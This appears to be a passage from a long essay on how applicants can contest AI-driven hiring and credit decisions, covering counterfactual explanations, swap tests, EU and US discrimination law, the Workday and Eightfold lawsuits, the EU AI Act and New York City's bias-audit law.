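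Contesting a decision with a counterfactual relies on the intuition that similar people deserve the same decision. Suppose the model rejects Anna with 36 months of experience but would invite her with 37. If both CVs deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be inviting her with 37 months. The intuition may also fail, since a lender can have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently if only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

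Intuitively, more experience should never hurt an applicant. If that is right, and LIME gives experience a negative score using a formula that fits the model closely enough, then some of the model's estimates for similar CVs must be wrong. But those estimates might be 0.20 where the truth is 0.30, and the employer would still have been right to reject all of those applicants.

An anchor is a set of features that is nearly always enough to produce the same decision in similar cases. Suppose the model rejects 95% of similar CVs that show under four years of experience, and Anna believes that a certain professional qualification should guarantee an interview. If she is right, and a tenth of similar CVs show both the qualification and under four years of experience, the model must wrongly reject at least 5% of similar CVs, because exceptions to the anchor can account for at most 5%. This doesn't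 establish that the model was wrong about Anna. If she has the qualification and it is sufficient, she can prove that her rejection was wrong without the anchor.

Most models make errors somewhere, so an employer could accept any of these findings and still defend its decision about Anna.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards: conflicting predictions from equally good models, incorrect data, and relevant facts the system did not use.

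Conflicting predictions arise because training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the employer could equally well have ended up with any of 100 models, of which 65 would reject Anna and 35 would invite her. If rejecting her is right, 35 of the models are wrong about her. If inviting her is right, 65 are. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of being wrong:

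chance of error ≥ min(share that invite, share that reject).

This assumes that her data are correct and that the employer has no good reason to prefer its own model. The figure on the right can never exceed 50%, so it can't by itself establish that a rejection was more likely wrong than right. It is still a good reason for a human to review the rejection. Agreement between the models would prove little, because all 100 could have learned the same bias from the same hiring records.

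The idea suits small models that an organisation trains itself. Nobody will train 100 large language models to decide Anna's case. Her employer could instead compare several existing models and prompts that predict job performance equally well. To check this, it would need to know how past applicants performed in the job, which it never learns about the people it rejected.

A decision based on wrong data is simpler to contest. Suppose the software that extracted the text from Anna's CV dropped one of her jobs, so the model received three years of experience instead of five. If the corrected CV scores above 0.50, the employer can defend the rejection only by disputing its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people see the data about them and try a limited number of alternative inputs, so that they can find such errors. For a language model, this is probably the most useful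 of their proposals, because Anna can check the text herself and rerunning the model takes little compute.

Sometimes the data are correct but incomplete. When software flags a student for cheating, the student may have handwritten notes and earlier drafts that were not part of the software's input. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that for an ideal predictor, extra information never raises the expected number of wrong decisions. Real models are not ideal, and a conventional credit model has no input for an unexpected fact, so the applicant has to argue with a person about how much that fact should count.

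A language model could score Anna's CV again with her new reference letter included. A higher score might only mean that the model gives higher scores to longer or more flattering applications, so the employer should check how similar letters change other applicants' scores before giving the new score much weight.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a claim to these kinds of evidence when a decision is automated. Its right to express one's point of view fits well with submitting new facts. They also say the right to an explanation arguably covers test access to the model and information about conflicting models. The CJEU has not gone that far, since it suggested varying CK's data but left that to the company.

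### Is a counterfactual enough to start a review?

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They require only enough information to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual that reveals an error in similar cases might meet that standard. The two papers therefore disagree more about how much a person should have to show than about what counterfactuals can show.

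A counterfactual can also help someone work out which neglected fact to raise. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned a link between vegan diets and iron deficiency. But this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He can use the counterfactual to argue this if he knows enough about nutrition and his illness to see the connection.

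Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. A mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, for example, would notice the error only if the bank happened to give her a counterfactual about that ratio. Showing her the record would be easier and more reliable.

Huang and Grote would let people query the model themselves, to stop decision-makers from disclosing only harmless counterfactuals. A case worker who knows the system and the law would help, and the number of queries would be limited because unrestricted queries could reveal private information or let someone copy the model. Huang and Grote accept that this costs more than automatically sending everyone one counterfactual.

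If a language model's answers vary, each query should be run many times. A case worker who had seen redundant signs before could also save Anna queries by telling her to change her name and the chess club in the same query.

### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks applicants need details of the model less than they need reasons they can argue about. People expect a judge to explain a decision by setting out the facts, the rules and the argument that connects them, not by describing which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski would hold a bank that buys credit scores to the same standard. In research that Górski cites, people who received technical explanations were often unsure how to interpret them. Lawyers, who are used to facts and arguments, found it hard to work with text that software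 had highlighted as important.

A justification would help Anna. If the employer writes that the job requires four years of experience, she can dispute how it counted hers, whether the job needs that much, and whether everyone it invited had that much.

But an employer defending its own decision differs from a judge, whose reasons a neutral court can review on appeal. The comparison also fails when a decision's legality depends on why it was made. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex breaks the law even if it could have rejected her for a good reason.

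### When reliance on sex is itself the wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside because a decision can be epistemically correct and still discriminate. Suppose managers at Anna's employer have always given women worse appraisals. Women with her record are then less likely to get a good appraisal, so a model that predicts appraisals would be accurate if it marked her down for her sex.

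Discrimination law therefore changes what a counterfactual can prove. Anna doesn't have to show that she deserved the interview, only that the employer treated her less favourably because she is a woman. Her CV scores 0.40, but it scores 0.60 with a man's name and a men's chess club. That difference concerns her own application, and it is the unequal treatment she is complaining about.

Huang and Grote argue that such a counterfactual should count even if it isn't the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Even if one more year of experience would also have got her the interview, the employer isn't excused. They also point out that changing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were changed, but invite her if both were changed. The number of combinations to test grows quickly.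 Even with only one alternative for each characteristic, there are 7 combinations for three characteristics and 31 for five.

A counterfactual is less conclusive when the feature it changes is not itself protected. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was the subject of a discrimination case over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Huang and Grote explain that it would not be enough to show that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He would also need evidence that his illness had lowered the result and that it was not relevant to the work.

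### Who has to prove what in Europe

Because employers usually hold the evidence, EU equality law shifts the burden of proof. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. The rule appears in the separate directives on sex, on racial or ethnic origin, and on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work.

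A properly run swap test on Anna's CV should be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer in a direct discrimination claim. The employer could answer that the test used a different model version, that scores vary just as much among women's names, or that a recruiter rejected her for an unrelated reason. It could not defend marking women down by arguing that this made its predictions more accurate, because EU law allows direct sex discrimination in recruitment only in narrow cases, such as a job that genuinely requires a person of one sex. In an indirect discrimination claim, Anna would rely on group results, and the employer could try to justify its criterion.

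A rejected applicant may not be able to get a swap test, but the employer's refusal to disclose information can then help her case. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice to a German company that was advertising for someone with her skills. It rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. In 2012 the CJEU held in her case (C-415/10) that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose any information among the facts that support a presumption of discrimination.

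An older judgment, *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), concerned a pay system that employees could not understand. The court held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large group of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A language model that nobody can explain closely resembles that pay system, although Anna would still need comparable figures for a large group.

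If the applicant wins, she will probably get compensation rather than the job, because the employer only denied her an interview. In sex discrimination cases, EU law lets a country cap the compensation only where the employer proves that the applicant's only loss was its refusal to consider the application.

### How American claims differ

In an American claim of intentional discrimination, the claimant bears the burden of proof throughout. The employer only has to state a lawful reason, and the claimant then tries to show that it is a pretext. The Supreme Court held in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) that a jury may infer discrimination if it disbelieves the employer's reason. An employer that gives an unfaithful explanation can therefore have it used as evidence against them.

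Suppose the employer tells Anna that it rejected her for lack of experience. Deleting the experience line from her CV lowers her score, but the employer could reply that her experience, though better than none, was still too short. Putting the same line in Daniel's CV is a better test. He scores 0.60 with exactly her experience, so lack of experience does not explain why she fell short.

Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, Anna need only show that sex was a motivating factor. The employer can still avoid paying damages if it proves that it would have rejected her anyway. It could not prove this from the model's scores, because Anna clears the threshold when the signs of her sex are removed. People claiming age discrimination have to show that they would have succeeded but for their age.

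Intent is harder to establish when the employer didn't know what its software was doing. At a hearing in Mobley's case, Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if the employer knew this. An employer that keeps using the system after receiving Anna's swap results would therefore be in a weaker position.

Disparate impact claims avoid this difficulty. According to the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the claimant must show a significant disparity for a protected group, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity. Under Title VII, the employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Title VII also lets the claimant challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. A claimant can therefore win without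 showing which words in a CV counted against the applicant.

The federal government has stopped supporting such claims, though people can still sue on their own. The EEOC backed Mobley early in his case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

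### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley is African American, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every application failed. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so a model could infer his race, sex and approximate age.

Workday argued that it only sells software and is not an employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates to it the task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She considered a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects graduates of Black colleges and sells it to employers that don't know. If only employers could be liable, it seemed that nobody would be liable for this intentional discrimination.

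In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. She held that common evidence can establish for all of them whether Workday's system disadvantages older people, even though employers give its output different weight. One of the tools in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with the job advertisement and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

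In June 2026 the judge allowed another plaintiff's disability claim to proceed on the theory that hiring algorithms can pick up on proxies for disability. The plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma according to HR Dive, alleges that the algorithms can detect medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The court has yet to decide whether Workday's tools do this.

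More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for class actions as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

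Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or no response, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most job applications fail anyway. A tool could noticeably reduce older applicants' chances, and nearly all of them would still get a rejection or no response.

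Explanations have played almost no part in the case so far. The applicants inferred from the timing of emails that the decisions were automated, and the main disputes have been about who is liable, who holds the data and whether the software scored anyone. A swap test could work without the missing ages, because a tester only needs to change details such as the graduation year and compare the results. But the tester would need access to the tools, and if a tool returns only a few labels, the test would miss any effect too small to change a CV's label.

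### The claims against Eightfold

A lawsuit against Eightfold, another company that makes hiring software, concerns access to data. In Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), two job applicants allege that Eightfold secretly collects information about applicants, much of it inaccurate, and scores them from 0 to 5 for employers. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly gives people labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their application.

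The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports about people that companies compile for lenders, employers and others. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining such a report. It must also give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of the report, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains. The applicants suing the screening company say they never had the chance to correct mistakes.

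In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. The company argues that the Act does not apply to software that analyses information applicants supply for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The outcome may therefore depend on where the information came from. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports the allegation that Eightfold also compiles data from social media profiles and other online sources.

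The plaintiffs do not need to show discrimination or explain how the model calculates its scores. If they win, applicants could see the software's record of them before the employer makes a final decision. Someone in Anna's position could then point out that a job is missing from the record in time to be considered for an interview.

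## What bias-audit rules demand of these tools

A right to an explanation helps only people who use it, and many rejected applicants never suspect they have a case. Bias-audit rules instead place duties on the organisations that build and use these systems, whether or not anyone complains. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them and document the results. New York City requires employers to publish bias statistics about their hiring tools. Neither law prescribes attention maps, Shapley values or any other explanation method, so these tools matter legally only if they help an organisation meet these more general duties.

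### Who counts as the provider

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The Act's definition of a provider, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. Anna's employer, which rents a language model, is therefore probably both provider and deployer of a recruitment system if it writes the instructions, sets the threshold and runs CVs through the model. An employer that buys a finished screening product is normally only the deployer.

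An employer in this position depends on the model company, for example to keep an old version available for testing. Under the Act as the European Union amended it in 2026, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. If someone else turns a system into a high-risk one, the Act also requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow testing. This second duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly prohibited such a change, which a company that sells a general-purpose assistant could easily do in its terms.

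### The AI Act article by article

Most of these duties start in December 2027 for recruitment and credit systems. They call for different kinds of evidence:

| Article | Main duty | What would satisfy it | Role of explanation tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce risks to fundamental rights, and test the system | Outcome statistics and swap tests | Optional; can help to find what to fix |
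| 10, data governance | Examine the data sets for bias and mitigate it | Statistics on the data | Optional |
| 11 and Annex IV, documentation | Show authorities that the system complies | Documentation with test reports | Optional |
| 12, record-keeping | Record events automatically | Logs | None |
| 13, transparency | Enable deployers to interpret the output | Instructions for use | The instructions must describe any that the system has |
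| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand and overrule the system | Trained staff with authority to overrule | Mentioned as an example |
| 15, accuracy | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness | Error rates and stress tests | None |
| 27, impact assessment | Assess risks to affected groups before first use | Documentation | None |

Article 9 is the best fit for swap tests. It requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The employer could decide, for example, that the selection-rate ratio must be at least 0.8 and that swapping every sign of sex may change the decision for at most 1% of CVs. But the provider chooses the metrics, so it could test only a change of name, which makes no difference to Anna's score, and report that the system passed. For recruitment systems, the provider normally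 also does the formal compliance assessment, so no outsider has to approve that choice beforehand.

Article 10 concerns a model's data more than its behaviour. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 10*, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A set of test CVs with equally qualified women and men could pass this examination even if the model marks down CVs that mention women's clubs. The article is easier to apply to a company that trains its own model than to an employer that only writes a prompt and can't see the training data. For systems developed without training a model, the article covers only the testing data, but it is unclear whether a tool built on somebody else's trained model counts as such a system.

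The documentation rules come closest to requiring bias statistics. Under Annex IV, providers must record how they measured potentially discriminatory impacts and include dated, signed test reports. These documents go to the authorities rather than to applicants.

### Interpreting a score without explaining it

Supporters of explanation tools usually point to Article 13, which requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This could mean that an employer needs to see which words produced a score of 0.40. But a recruiter can also interpret a score by knowing how it relates to results. If 40% of past applicants who scored 0.40 turned out to be suitable, the recruiter can interpret Anna's 0.40 without knowing why she got it.

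The list in the European Commission's *Article 13* supports the weaker reading. The instructions for use must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. The list also includes the system's performance for specific groups of people, "when appropriate". This is more useful for a bias audit, because a deployer could learn from it that the tool makes more mistakes about women.

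The European Commission's *Article 14* says that the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, "for example", the interpretation tools available. Because these tools are only an example, the article permits an attribution tool but doesn't require one. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could strengthen that tendency. In the University of Washington experiment, people who showed little bias on their own copied a biased system's recommendations. An employer would therefore get better evidence of effective oversight by inserting some biased recommendations into its recruiters' work and counting how many they overruled.

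Anna's employer does not have to do an impact assessment under Article 27 if it is an ordinary private company. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits the duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. These organisations have to describe the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A deployer could meet these requirements with a careful description, without testing the model.

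### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare results by ethnicity, an auditor must know or estimate applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as a special category of data, like health and religion. Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit by sex or age needs only an ordinary legal basis.

The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect bias. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted to relax the condition from strict necessity to simple necessity, but lawmakers restored the stricter test. The article states that it does not require the organisations that gained the permission to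 look for bias.

Article 4a also affects which tests an organisation can run, because it allows the use of special-category data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. A swap test works on invented CVs, so an organisation would struggle to justify using real people's ethnicity for one. It would have a much stronger case for using that data to compare actual results by ethnic group, because the comparison requires data about real applicants.

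Other conditions make outside checks harder. The organisation must not let other parties access the data, which complicates an independent audit, though the organisation could calculate each group's figures itself and share only the totals. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If a rejected applicant sues later, the records that could have shown the original gap between groups may be gone.

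### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Their main duties, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, are to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it on their website and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. It was one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

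The required statistic is an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The combinations matter because, in the audit by An's team, the penalty for Black men nearly disappeared when results were averaged over all Black applicants.

If a tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a gap at the employer's own threshold. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median of 0.30. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews applicants who score at least 0.50, and 10 women and 20 men do, women are half as likely to get an interview.

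An employer can comply with outcome statistics alone, without a swap test or an explanation. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though anyone suing under discrimination law could use that figure as evidence. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it would not have tested Mobley's claims on those two grounds.

The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and publish nothing. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Outsiders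 cannot tell how many of the other employers broke the law and how many were outside its scope.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city department that enforces Local Law 144 and called its enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. Among 32 companies, the comptroller found 17 potential violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. A regulator most needs to find these employers, and applicants can't easily report them without knowing that they use AI.

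Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more published ratios, but it would not show why a ratio is low or whether the applicants' qualifications account for it.

### Standards and guidance

Technical standards could fill the gaps in the AI Act. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. But the standards have been delayed, which the European Union gave as one reason for its 2026 amendments, so providers have had to interpret words like "sufficiently transparent" themselves.

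appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an unofficial guide for engineers, connects explainability techniques to several clauses of Article 13. It treats them as one way to collect the required information. In Britain, the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute went further in *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), which discusses LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and attention-based systems by name. That guidance helps organisations choose a method, but it doesn't make any of them compulsory.

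A standard that did name methods would have to decide whom the explanation is for. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) identifies four audiences in European legal requirements: the data science team, the person operating the system, the affected citizen, and the regulator, judge or auditor. A list of scores for 200 words might help an engineer find a fault but be useless to Anna.

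The assessment would also have to cover the explanation tool itself. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) points out that many explanation methods meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. If an employer uses a second language model to explain the first one's decisions, it is unclear whether an assessor should examine the two together. Gyevnar and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, found little guidance on how to certify an explanation method.

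### Scoring the methods against the Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which explanation methods fit which articles of the Act. They reviewed 30 surveys, which together covered more than 100 methods, and kept the ten methods cited by at least ten surveys. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers revised every one using the literature.

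A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article requires. For Article 86, the individual's right to an explanation, the explanation must be faithful, stable and short. The team also considered partly necessary that nobody can easily manipulate it. Each required property has a weight λ: 1 if it is mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if it is only partly required. A method's score for a group of properties is

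w = Σ (λ × rating / 5) / Σ λ.

Anchors, the method that looks for features nearly always sufficient for the same decision, got a 1 for stability and a 3 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness score is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33. The overall score is the average of the three groups. For Article 86, the formula gives these results for four of the methods (DiCE generates counterfactuals):

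| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the documentation duties in Article 11 (0.76). LIME, Anchors and DiCE were ruled out for Article 11 because they explain single decisions, while the documentation must describe the whole system.

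Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove compliance, and there are good reasons to think the ranking is less reliable than such precise scores imply. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness assumes exact Shapley values, which are impractical to compute for a long CV, and Bilodeau and colleagues' results cast doubt even on exact values. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings fell from 5 to 3, its overall score for Article 86 would be 0.67, just below that of Anchors.

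The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2. They didn't similarly test changes to the ratings of the methods, although those are at least as open to dispute. They didn't assess attention maps or swap tests either, so their results can't show whether SHAP serves an auditor better than changing the words.

In an earlier, more pessimistic review, *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and company directors' duty to check advice for plausibility. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that existing methods don't fully provide them. The main weaknesses were correctness and the lack of any estimate of confidence in an explanation. The two papers are compatible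 because Sovrano and colleagues rank methods against one another, and even the best could fall short of what the law requires.

### Could these tools become central to bias audits?

The best legal argument for explanation tools comes from the duties to reduce bias, not from the transparency rules. Suppose an employer has to fix a selection-rate ratio of 0.6 and removes names from all CVs, but the ratio doesn't change because clubs and titles still signal the applicants' sex. Outcome statistics show that the repair failed but not what to try next. Attributions could suggest words to test, and swapping those words could then confirm which ones matter. Many of these tests need only the model's answers, so an employer that rents its model can run them too.

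However, an organisation often wouldn't need attributions. It could try several fixes, such as hiding the interests section or changing the instructions, and keep the one that closes the gap without making the predictions worse. For an auditor who only has to establish whether women do worse, explaining individual decisions is a lot of unnecessary work.

The law may also spread explanation tools without improving them. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) point out in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the AI Act sets no precise threshold for explainability. They still expected cautious companies to treat it as a requirement in practice, and feared that governance would become box-ticking. Their prediction rested partly on a proposed EU liability directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. The Commission has since withdrawn that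 proposal, so companies have one less reason to buy such tools. The worry about box-ticking remains, because a coloured map of a CV looks like evidence and is easy to produce.

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object to relying on explanations at all. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the original material, from explanation, in which the organisation tells them about it. An organisation that explains itself chooses what to reveal, and they saw no outside check on whether its account was accurate. They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a learning algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Seeing those inputs would probably have helped the victims more than a better-written explanation.

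Tests that remove or replace words therefore deserve a central role much more than attention maps or single attribution scores do. An outsider can repeat a swap test and see how changing the words affects the decision. But a swap test can't establish how a whole group fares, so it can't replace outcome statistics.

### Better rules

The easiest improvement would be to specify what organisations must log. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. A recruitment system could arguably comply by recording that it scored a CV at 10:42, without recording the CV's text, the instructions or the model version. A useful log would contain all of these and every answer the model gave. Deployers generally have to keep logs for at least six months, which is far too short for a dispute like the Austrian credit case. Longer storage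 conflicts with the GDPR's emphasis on deletion, so a sensible rule would tie the period to the deadline for bringing a claim.

Logs are of limited use if nobody outside the organisation can rerun the decision. With query access, an auditor could submit altered CVs to the real system, using the employer's own instructions and threshold, instead of relying on the employer's preferred explanation. Bordt and colleagues' work supports this approach, and Article 77 of the AI Act already contains a version of it. If the documentation is not enough to establish a breach, a public body that protects fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. Extending such access to accredited independent auditors would catch more problems, though it would need limits like those Huang and Grote propose for applicants' queries. The provider would also have to keep retired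 versions of its model available for testing.

Mandatory faithfulness tests would make most sense where explanations matter legally, as they do when US lenders refuse credit. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that explanation methods need agreed metrics and baselines. A regulator could require a tool to find rules deliberately planted in a model, including one that uses two redundant signs of a person's sex, and to do better than random scores. The regulator should keep the rules secret and change them regularly, or developers will tune their tools to the test.

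A law could instead require simpler models, which would remove much of the need for such tests. Chung and colleagues read the American credit rules as already excluding any system whose principal factors nobody can isolate. Gyevnar and colleagues note that explanations taken directly from a simple model are, by design, true to its decision process. However, such models are usually somewhat less accurate.

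As a compromise, Anna's employer could use a language model only to extract facts from each CV, such as years of experience and qualifications, and then score those facts with a published formula. Everyone could then see how much each fact counts. The language model could still misread women's CVs more often than men's, but an auditor could check for this by swapping the signs of sex in the CVs and comparing the extracted facts. A career break could still act as a proxy for sex if the formula included it, but Anna and her lawyer could see how much weight it carried.
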